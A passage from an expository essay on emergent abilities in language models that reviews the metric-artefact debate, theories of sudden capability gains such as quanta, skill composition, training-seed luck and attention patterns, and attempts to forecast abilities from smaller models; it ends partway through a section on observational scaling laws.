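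GPT-3's exact-match accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 11.9 per cent at 6.7 billion parameters to 55.5 per cent at 13 billion. If we treat each answer as two independent digits, this implies that accuracy per digit rose from about 34 to 74 per cent. With three digits per answer, it would have risen from about 49 to 82 per cent. Exact match made the improvement look more sudden, but much of it also appears in the accuracy per digit.

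### Three tests of the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, giving the models two examples beforehand. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size, but token edit distance, calculated from the same outputs, improved smoothly. When they generated more test questions, every model scored above chance even on accuracy. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*<sup>*L*</sup> predicts.

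At the time, OpenAI offered outside users only four sizes of these models: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They couldn't test the 13-billion-parameter model, the size at which arithmetic improves sharply. A smooth line through four points can't rule out a sudden change between the last two. Berti and colleagues add that the graph of accuracy with extra questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 per cent to almost 100 look gradual.

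The second test covered BIG-bench as a whole. Schaeffer and colleagues reason that if jumps reflect real changes in the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. They applied the breakthroughness formula, which they call the emergence score, and found possible jumps under at most 5 of 39 metrics. In a list that Wei had annotated by hand, jumps appeared under 4 of the 39, and two metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of them. These two are exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

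The 92 per cent figure proves little unless we know what share of all BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps would appear under them whatever their cause. The cut-off for emergence also matters. According to Berti and colleagues, the analysis counted a score as emergent only above 100, whereas they would consider anything from 20 upwards. Their example of a model improving from 20 to 90 per cent would fail both standards, which is more of a problem for the formula than for either side.

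Schaeffer and colleagues also took tasks on which the LaMDA models jumped under the multiple-choice grade metric and rescored them with the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. The jumps disappeared, though Berti and colleagues count only three tasks for which this was shown. Some jumps would probably also appear by chance, because BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and ten model families, which makes up to 88,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues estimate about a million).

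In the third test, they tried to produce jumps in image models, where to their knowledge nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error fell below a fixed cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They produced the same effect in networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network got every image in a set right, with up to five images in a set. A network that classifies 60 per cent of single images correctly would get about 8 per cent of five-image sets entirely right, while one that classifies 90 per cent correctly would get about 59 per cent.

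This shows that a metric can create a jump without any sudden change in the model, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Abilities too rare to see

Even with the right metric, a test with too few questions can miss a weak ability. Suppose a model answers one question in a thousand correctly, on average. On a test of 100 questions, it will score zero with probability 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90 per cent. The tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. The ten-token example with *p* = 0.50 has almost exactly this success rate, so a model that gets half the tokens right would usually appear unable to do the task on a 100-question test.

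In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) estimate a model's success rate on a question by asking it repeatedly. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers from the model until *r* of them are correct, where *r* is usually 1 or 2. If that takes *K* answers, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. They stop at about 100,000 answers if the model has not succeeded by then. Unlike an ordinary test, which has a fixed number of attempts, PassUntil makes most of its attempts on the questions that are hardest for the model.

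Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The small ones had success rates of around one in 100,000, and the rates improved steadily with model size. One task was Emoji Movie, in which the model has to name a film from a row of emoji. Wei and colleagues list it among the tasks on which performance first rose with PaLM, whose smallest version has 8 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues' 2.4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 0.26 per cent of attempts. At that rate, a model would score zero on a 100-question test about three times in four.

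A rare success counts as ability only if random guessing would succeed even less often. Random guessing produces a given three-digit number about once in a thousand tries. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as *It*, because a model could produce those titles by chance. The method doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options already succeeds a quarter of the time and hides small improvements.

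Using PassUntil, Hu and colleagues also found growth that compounding errors do not explain. If the loss on each token follows the same power law, the success rate on a whole answer is *e*<sup>−*cN*<sup>−α</sup></sup>, and log(−log(success rate)) plotted against log *N* is a straight line. The length of the answer affects only *c*, which shifts the line without bending it. They tested eight tasks in which the model has to pick up an artificial pattern from four examples. On five of them, the line bent toward faster growth, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes in 100,000 attempts.

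Hu and colleagues prove that growth on multi-step problems slows down, rather than accelerating, if success on each step follows its own power law. The easy steps improve quickly at first, and then the hardest step limits success on the whole problem. The acceleration must therefore have another cause, and they suggest one involving competing mechanisms inside the network. The evidence is limited to small models and 20 questions per task. Still, Wei and colleagues had classified this group of tasks as smoothly increasing, so people who judge curves by eye can miss an acceleration as well as see one that isn't there.

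### When only the right answer will do

Wei's simpler reply to the objection is that people often want exactly correct answers. If someone asks for 15 + 23, the answer should be 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help anyone judge whether the model can add. Berti and colleagues make a similar complaint about token edit distance. A model that answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000.

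This is a good defence of exact match as a measure of usefulness, but a weaker defence of emergence, because the definition of emergence also includes unpredictability, and even the right metric to care about can miss progress that another metric would reveal. Wei partly concedes this, saying that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it let researchers predict when exact match will rise, but he had seen no substantial evidence of that.

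He also denies that smooth metrics remove every jump. Wei and colleagues had already tried metrics that give partial credit on three BIG-bench tasks in which the model writes its answer, and the scores rose at the same scale under all of them. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that one of those metrics, BLEU, is itself sharp. It compares runs of one to four words with those in a reference answer and multiplies the results, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four. Their simulations suggest that ROUGE, another of the metrics, also magnifies small differences in error rate.

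On the six emergent tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, the loss on the correct answer improved among small models even while their scores stayed near chance, which supports the objection that the jumps come from the metric. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss also began to improve faster at about the scale where the scores rose. Wei points to the clearest case, transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss has a large kink. This kink is harder to attribute to the metric than a jump in scores is, because the loss gives credit for every small gain in probability.

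The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts most of the objection but still thinks that some emergence is real. *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost nothing to almost certain. Someone who had measured the height of the jumps would not be surprised. With a long piece of reasoning, though, nobody may know what to measure. The model has to get a series of steps right, one mistake can ruin everything after it, and it may be unclear what the steps are until someone has solved the problem. So even a researcher who could predict a model's loss perfectly might not know which new problems it will solve with ten times the compute.

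Schaeffer and colleagues are right that jumps are an effect of the metric on tasks whose parts we can list and score, such as the digits of a sum. But as Barak points out, we have no such list for many tasks that matter for AGI, such as original research. A jump on those tasks may still surprise us even if it is an effect of the metric.

### A Korean case

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) uses programs to generate multi-step questions about Korean customs together with worked solutions, so the steps are known. One set asks for dates. A question might mention what somebody said on a national holiday in 1993 and ask for the lunar date three days after that person's birthday. The model has to identify the year, find the date of the holiday, interpret an expression such as "the day before yesterday", add the days and convert the result to the lunar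 calendar. A second set asks for a person's zodiac animal. Each set has 50 questions.

The average scores of 19 models stay close to zero and then rise quickly as training compute increases, which looks like a standard case of emergence. Son and colleagues place the threshold at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. But they calculate compute as 6*ND*, which gives only about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Qwen2.5-14B, the model where they say the rise begins.

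GPT-4o, as the judge, identified the step containing the first error in each wrong answer. Below are the percentages of date questions on which two models were still right after each step.

| Model | Year | Holiday | Expression | Adding days | Lunar date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 76 | 54 | 40 | 28 |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 100 | 74 | 52 | 16 | 0 |

GPT-4o's results show how errors accumulate. No single step is particularly hard for it, but after the first step it completes each one correctly on 70 to 76 per cent of the questions it has got right so far, and it ends with a score of 28. Son and colleagues fitted straight lines to the weaker models' scores at each step, and these predicted the stronger models' scores well at every step except the last. In the zodiac questions, the last step is simple division, which hardly seems like a new ability. They conclude that accumulated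 errors may explain the apparent emergence.

Their figures only partly fit that conclusion. EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG, does almost as well as GPT-4o on the first three steps but much worse on the last two. If both models failed because small errors add up at a steady rate, the gap between them would widen gradually. On the zodiac questions, EXAONE drops from 22 per cent correct before the final division to 2 per cent after it, while GPT-4o stays at 32 per cent. Success on that step seems to differ greatly between models. The numbers are small (16 per cent is eight questions) and a language model decided where each answer went wrong, so these results do not prove that an ability appears suddenly. But they suggest that a jump can remain within a single step after a task is broken into steps.

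### Scores against loss

Jumps on multiple-choice tests are harder to explain by accumulation, because the answer can be a single letter, and with *L* = 1 there is nothing to multiply. The metric can still hide progress, since a model's probability for the correct option may rise from 0.2 to 0.4 without becoming the highest. But a benchmark averages over many questions of different difficulty, so the total would jump only if the model started getting many of them right at about the same scale.

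Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores on such tests against loss instead of model size or compute. They trained more than 30 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer generally scored about the same as a large one with the same loss.

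On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then improved steadily. The four are MMLU, a Chinese examination called C-Eval, and two sets of mathematical word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. The threshold was about the same for all four, even though they differ in language and answer format.

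For the two examinations, Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave the correct option, a continuous metric that should show small improvements. It stayed at the level of guessing until the same threshold. The Brier score fell earlier, but it can fall without the model getting better at identifying the correct answer. On a question with four options, a model that gives one option, picked at random, a probability of 1 scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, which averages 1.5 (lower is better). A model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 always scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its guesses, and only an average below 0.75 shows that it is doing better than guessing. The models did not get below that level until their loss passed the threshold.

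In the second test by Schaeffer and colleagues, jumps disappeared when they scored LaMDA with the Brier score. This result is weaker evidence because part of the smooth improvement may have come from less confident guessing. Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities on multiple-choice tasks, and that the probabilities of right and wrong options moved apart only at a certain scale.

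An earlier study, *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), found much the same pattern when it compared 12 BIG-bench tasks that improve steadily with 6 that show a breakthrough. On the breakthrough tasks, accuracy rose once the model's perplexity (*e* raised to the loss) fell below 8, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.1. This may be close to 2.2 by coincidence, because losses depend on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues warn against comparing losses across different collections of text.

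Du and colleagues found that scores stay flat and then climb gradually, without the leap that the word "emergent" suggests. Still, nobody could have predicted the start of this climb from the MMLU results of models with a loss above 2.2, whether measured by accuracy or by the probability of the correct option. Scores on easier benchmarks were already improving and might have given some warning. Du and colleagues do not predict further thresholds at lower losses.

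### If the gains are smooth

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about most of the published cases, scaling would still be a possible route to AGI. A model that gets 90 per cent of ten-token answers right is far more useful than one that gets 11 per cent, even if its accuracy on single tokens improved gradually. A steady trend is also a better reason to expect further progress than a series of unexpected jumps. But the trend would have to continue for a long time. At an error rate of 1 per cent per step, a model completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-step task almost never. To complete the longer task as often as the shorter one, it would need an error rate of about 0.1 per cent.

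Wei and colleagues reason that because models have unexpectedly gained new abilities, larger models may gain others. This argument is weaker if a finer test would have shown that the earlier models already had those abilities in part. The jumps would then reflect poor measurement and give us little reason to expect abilities of which current models have no trace. Anyone arguing that planning or scientific discovery will appear in this way would have to rely on the cases that survive a change of metric, such as the loss thresholds and the accelerating curves from PassUntil. Those cases are few, and they come from multiple-choice exams, school mathematics and artificial puzzles.

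Smooth progress does not help rule AGI out, either. A score of zero on 100 questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 per cent. A model that got 70 per cent of tokens right would have about that success rate on ten-token answers. Anyone who treats such a zero as evidence that a model lacks an ability must first show that the model also shows no sign of it on a finer metric.

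## What causes sudden gains in ability?

Some sudden gains remain when researchers replace a strict metric with a more lenient one, so something in the models or their training must explain them. Examples include the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found and the split between failed and successful runs in counting and addition. Models may learn skills in separate pieces, many tasks may need several skills at once, or chance may determine when a training run finds a solution. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about further scaling.

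### Small jumps inside a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, try to explain how abilities can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. They suppose that models learn in indivisible pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a small algorithm or another basic skill, and a model either has it or lacks it. Some quanta help to predict many tokens and others very few, and models learn them roughly in order of how often they help. A larger model can hold more quanta, and a larger body of text contains enough examples to learn the rarer ones.

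In an invented example, each token needs exactly one skill, and the loss on a token is 2 if the model lacks that skill and 0 if it has it. The share of tokens that need the *k*th most useful skill is proportional to 1/*k*<sup>2</sup>. Before the model learns any skills, its average loss is 2.

| Skill, in order of learning | Share of tokens that need it | Average loss after learning it |
|---|---|---|
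| Finishing common words | 60.8% | 0.78 |
| Closing brackets and quotation marks | 15.2% | 0.48 |
| Continuing a numbered list | 6.8% | 0.35 |
| Matching verbs to distant subjects | 3.8% | 0.27 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 2.4% | 0.22 |

Someone who tested only addition would see no progress while the model learned the first four skills, and then complete success. The average loss would fall by just 0.05 when the model learned addition. With thousands of skills, each step would be too small to see in the average.

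In general, Michaud and colleagues assume that the *k*th quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>. The loss that remains after *n* quanta comes from all the rarer ones, and adding up their shares gives a power law:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

The example above has α = 1. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to model size, so the loss falls as a power law in model size with the same exponent α.

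Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks to check that this can happen. The input is a string of zeros and ones. The first 500 digits identify the subtask, and the network must determine whether three particular digits among the other 100 contain an odd number of ones. Some subtasks come up far more often than others. Larger networks, and networks trained on more data, solved more subtasks, roughly from the most common to the rarest. Each subtask went from failure to success at a particular scale, while the average loss followed a power law. But the subtasks were separate by design, so the experiment shows only that the mechanism is possible.

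The evidence from language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for several sizes of Pythia, a family of language models from EleutherAI. On some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that those predictions draw on many quanta, each of which helps a little, though they admit that it might be simpler to treat learning as gradual. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model's parameters would have to change to improve each prediction. Many of the groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 that the theory implies, but the measurement is uncertain by at least 0.2.

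If the quantization model is right, scaling should bring many more jumps, but none would amount to general intelligence. Each new quantum is a narrow skill that is useful less often than the ones before it. A score on a broad test would jump only if models learned many of the skills it requires close together. Models would also still be very far from general intelligence. The Pythia models' loss falls as a power of their size, with an exponent of 0.083. At that rate, if each token needed one quantum, a model with a million quanta would still lack the right one on about 30 per cent of tokens, and a model with a billion would lack it on about 17 per cent.

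The formula's list of quanta is infinite, but a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn each one, so the amount of training text limits how many it can learn. With the same exponent, ten times as much text would allow about eight times as many quanta. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeating text creates no new rare skills, so repetition doesn't raise this limit. The list also excludes any skill that never helps to predict the training text.

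The theory also treats the quanta as independent, which Michaud and colleagues suspect is wrong. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls during training. A rival "domino" model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training time, comes closer to published results.

### Tasks that need several skills

A task that needs several skills can show a jump even if each skill improves gradually, because the model has to get every part right, as with exact-match scoring of a long answer. One weak skill can also keep the success rate low when the others are strong. Suppose a task needs three independent skills, and a model applies two of them correctly 90 per cent of the time and the third 10 per cent of the time. It succeeds at the whole task about 8 per cent of the time. Raising only the weak skill to 90 per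 cent increases the success rate to about 73 per cent.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, observed sudden gains in small image generators. They trained the models to draw a circle or a triangle, in red or blue, large or small, using images of only some of the eight combinations. The models first learned the combinations in the training data, then unseen ones that differed from those in one property, and then ones that differed in two. Success on unseen combinations came suddenly because it depended on getting every property right. Okawa and colleagues calculated accuracy as the product of three probabilities, one for each property, so the metric accounts for some of the suddenness, although someone who asks for a small blue triangle does want all three properties. The researchers compare their models to the mice and fruit flies that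 neuroscientists study, and warn against applying the results directly to large generative models. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites some evidence from language models, which learned component tasks before composite ones.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) instead derive a gradual improvement in ability. In their theory, each passage of text requires a few skills drawn at random from a long list, and multiple-choice questions test whether a model has understood the passage. For example, in a sentence where city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", grammar allows "they" to mean either group, so the reader must also know something about demonstrations. Arora and Goyal assume a scaling law like Chinchilla's and that mistakes on the questions track the part of the loss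 above *E*. They then prove that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills, rather than staying near zero and then jumping. They prefer to call this "slow emergence".

The results differ partly because the two teams measure single skills differently. Okawa and colleagues score colour separately from shape and size. Arora and Goyal test each skill on passages that also need other skills, so a model can't do well on one without already combining it with others. This suggests that a composite ability is less likely to jump if the training text already mixes its components. Ordinary text constantly mixes grammar with common knowledge, but it may seldom mix the skills that a new kind of experiment requires.

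Scaling looks more promising if models can combine skills than if they must learn each ability separately. There are about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ways to choose four skills from 10,000, roughly 300 times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training data, so a model that could handle even a tenth of these combinations would have to handle many it had never seen. New abilities could therefore keep appearing long after models had begun to gain basic skills more slowly. A jump towards general intelligence is also conceivable, since a system that had nearly all the necessary skills might improve at many tasks at once when it learned the last one. But combining existing skills doesn't supply a missing one. In Okawa and colleagues' experiments, models took considerably longer to learn combinations that involved rare concepts, and further training on new examples generally didn't teach them capabilities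 they lacked.

### The luck of a training run

The runs in the counting and addition experiments differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues attribute many jumps to this kind of chance variation. If a run's chance of success rises steadily from 20 to 50 to 80 per cent over three model sizes, a researcher who did one run at each size would still see a clean switch from failure to success about two-thirds of the time.

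Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments suggest that there is also a real threshold, but at a smaller model size than the jump. After training on numbers of up to 35 digits, the models had to add 40-digit numbers. One-layer models couldn't do it, however wide they were. At three layers, some runs suddenly succeeded, but the typical run needed more layers. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would therefore probably overestimate the size the task needs.

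Training large language models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took existing Qwen2.5 models, made 80 copies of each, reset part of every copy to random values and trained it further. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the new training data, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25 per cent or above. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around 25 per cent or higher. Guessing on these four-option questions gives 25 per cent, so most of this jump comes from learning to answer in the right format rather than from knowledge.

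In one grammar task, small transformers had to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. Their training examples fitted both the correct rule of English and a cruder rule based on word order. On sentences that distinguish the two, three-layer models scored around 70 per cent. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. Adding layers made the models more consistent but did not determine which rule they learned.

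Chance probably doesn't fully explain sudden gains in ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training across random seeds, although some runs differed substantially.

To the extent that Zhao and colleagues are right, larger models will often reliably learn what only some smaller models learn, by luck. We should then expect more jumps, but many of the new abilities could have appeared earlier in a lucky training run of a smaller model. One failed run is therefore poor evidence that models of that size can't learn a task. We can't infer from their account how many skills models can learn, or whether these include the skills AGI would need.

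### Learning where to look

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For each size they had ten runs with different seeds, and for each run 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They tested four abilities:

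- copying the last token of a string that appeared earlier in the prompt
- finishing a repeated word, such as "attention" after "atten"
- continuing a numbered list
- naming Mary at the end of a sentence in which John gives her something.

Each test used a single prompt, and a model passed if it gave the right token the highest probability. Runs of the same size passed at very different points in training. Some small models never learned to copy, but all twenty runs with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Because probability is a continuous metric, harsh scoring can't explain this jump.

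Baherwani and colleagues trace the change to attention. Each attention head has a pattern, a set of weights that determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. When the models learned to copy, two heads that had spread their weights almost evenly began to concentrate on particular tokens, much like the two heads in the induction mechanism. The researchers transplanted the patterns to test whether they caused the improvement.

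1. They took the first checkpoint that passed the test and the one before it, which failed.
2. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's pattern.
3. They ran the prompt through the earlier checkpoint, forced one head at a time to use its later pattern, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose.
4. They imposed the later patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together.

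Transplanting attention heads into the earlier model recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. Nothing else in the earlier model had changed, so it must already have had most of what it needed, apart from attending to the right parts of the input. Transplanting fewer heads had a smaller effect because the heads work together.

The transplant brought the abilities forward only slightly, because neighbouring checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The transplanted patterns also came from a model that could already do the task, and the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. Even copying is not a single ability, since a model could pass one copying prompt well before another. In the 410-million-parameter models, an average of 26 heads ranked in the top 16 for at least one copying prompt, but only 6 did so for every prompt.

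Artificial tasks helped show why the right pattern is hard to find. In one, a transformer was given 16 random binary digits and had to compute 16 more, each depending on three of the originals. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped whenever the model found which digits an output depended on. When Baherwani and colleagues biased its attention towards the right digits, it learned the whole task almost at once. With 32 digits, models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps except on the simplest patterns.

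Adding attention heads helped, perhaps because each head can learn the pattern separately. If each had a 2 per cent chance of learning it in a given stretch of training, the chance that at least one would is 15 per cent with 8 heads and 73 per cent with 64. This would explain how a steady increase in size could raise the odds of a sudden change. But adding layers did not help on this task and often made the models much worse. A different architecture, MLP-Mixer, learned the task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on a second task.

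We should therefore expect more jumps as larger models find patterns that smaller ones miss, especially in tasks that depend on a few details in a long text. A better architecture might find the same patterns with less compute. But the language models that Baherwani and colleagues studied all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the abilities were elementary. They therefore leave open whether more sophisticated abilities arise in the same way. Each jump they observed was also in a narrow skill, and they do not estimate how many useful patterns remain.

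### When is a jump emergence?

Researchers often compare sudden gains in ability to phase transitions, such as water turning to steam. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with only 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked the length of the words it produced, how many were real words and how varied its vocabulary was. Early in training, these measures changed together as the output went from fragments to coherent words, but the change wasn't visible in the loss curve. This is further evidence that an ability can change suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, even in a tiny model. But it comes from one model and one small collection of text, and the ability is little more than spelling. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so the metric may have produced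 part of the jump. The experiment also can't show the effect of scaling, because it didn't compare models of different sizes.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that a jump in a score is not enough to show emergence as understood in complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts. For example, we can predict what a gas will do from a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, without following every molecule. To show emergence in this sense, researchers would have to find a comparable simplification in a language model. Suppose a model's addition score rises from 10 to 80 per cent. The model might have learned a general procedure for carrying digits, or collected many separate tricks that together cover most sums. Either could produce the same score, but only the general procedure would give us reason to expect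 success on longer numbers.

Havlík thinks the word applies. He argues that a network's abilities arise from many simple units working together, as in other complex systems, and that nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single units. He also stresses that networks are sensitive to their starting point, citing a finding that changing one initial weight by about 10<sup>−10</sup> can matter as much as redrawing all the weights. That fits the differences between seeds. But sensitivity doesn't answer the objection, because a system can be sensitive and hard to predict without having any simpler organisation for a theory to describe.

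A better answer comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. Barez and colleagues describe a network that learned modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face. Researchers worked out the network's algorithm and found that it had formed gradually, well before the test score jumped. A short description of the algorithm therefore explains what the network can do. Nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings about grokking apply to the training of large language models.

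The stricter definition helps in judging how strong a jump is as evidence, but not in predicting how many jumps scaling will bring or whether the supply of skills will run out. A jump on a benchmark supports the ambitious conclusion, that scaling will probably suffice for AGI, much more strongly if the model has learned a general procedure that also works on unfamiliar tasks. Researchers have identified such procedures mainly for simple abilities such as copying and modular addition. The modest conclusion depends less on the stricter definition, because Dung defines AGI by what a system can do, whether or not its abilities are emergent in that sense.

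## Can a new ability be predicted before the larger model is trained?

Since GPT-3, several groups have tried to predict new abilities from smaller or weaker models, with mixed results. Their success matters because part of the case for not ruling out AGI this century is that new abilities seem to appear unpredictably. If nobody in 2019 could have predicted that GPT-3 would add three-digit numbers, perhaps nobody today can say what a model with a thousand times more compute will be unable to do. But people may have been surprised only because they had no good way to forecast at the time.

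### Predictable loss, surprising abilities

In 2022, when GPT-3 and Gopher were still among the leading models, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They observed that developers could calculate how much a given amount of compute would lower the loss, but could not predict what the resulting model would be able to do. Their examples included GPT-3's arithmetic and a series of Google models that write computer programs. The share of those programs that solved the problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

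Performance on one task can change quickly while the average loss falls smoothly, as in Michaud and colleagues' model. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (Ganguli et al., 2022) compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days.

Ganguli and colleagues also point out that people can ask a language model anything, so its developers may not know about a whole area of competence until someone tries it. To illustrate, they gave models descriptions of criminal defendants and asked whether each would reoffend, though they think nobody should use language models for this task. Accuracy rose with model size and approached that of COMPAS, an algorithm that scores defendants' risk. Larger models were also more biased towards wrongly predicting that Black defendants would reoffend. Someone could have forecast these results only after thinking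 to test models on this task.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a more successful attempt. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, but the forecasts for it still help show which abilities can be predicted and how far ahead.

### Extending a curve from small models

The most direct method is to train a series of small models the same way as the planned large one, fit a curve to their results and extend it. OpenAI first did this for GPT-4's loss, fitting a power law with a floor to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss closely matched the prediction.

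The second forecast was about an ability. HumanEval is a set of problems in which a model has to write short functions in the programming language Python. OpenAI estimated how often small models solved each problem, sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty, and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate:

$$-\text{mean}\big(\ln(\text{pass rate})\big) = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

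Here α and *k* are positive constants. Suppose that the left-hand side is 8, 4 and 2 for three small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. Their typical pass rates are about 0.03, 2 and 14 per cent. Each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, so three more would reduce it to 0.25, a pass rate of about 78 per cent. As with PassUntil, the tester has to sample enough answers to catch the smallest model's rare successes.

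OpenAI made the actual forecast using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded it before GPT-4's training ended. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group of problems, the one whose curve OpenAI published. It was almost as accurate for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

To estimate the pass rates, OpenAI needed every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once, given enough attempts, so the method doesn't cover abilities that small models lack entirely. OpenAI also reports that on a task called Hindsight Neglect, scores had fallen as size increased across several earlier models. Anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did well.

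Even the loss can be hard to extrapolate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of one with 268 million. Their success depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't see a scaling law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

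Even with careful tuning, forecasts far beyond the data were unreliable. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with different samples of training runs, the curves agreed near the data but separated further out, because their estimates of the loss floor varied widely. In a comparison of two transformer designs, one eventually overtook the other if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one, and it was impossible to tell from the data which assumption was right.

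### Pooling public models

Few researchers can afford to train their own series of models, and a developer typically releases only three to five sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used about 100 models that were already public. Developers differ in how much performance they get from the same compute, so the method first replaces compute with a measure of general capability as the scale for comparing models.

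To find that measure, Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. They then looked for weighted sums of the scores that captured most of the differences between models. Three sums accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation. The first, which was close to an overall average, accounted for nearly 80 per cent. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming.

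They then assumed two relationships. Within a family *f*, the capability measures *S* rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Across all families, the same measures determine the error rate *E* on some harder task:

$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{E}{1-E} \approx \beta^{\top} S + \alpha$$

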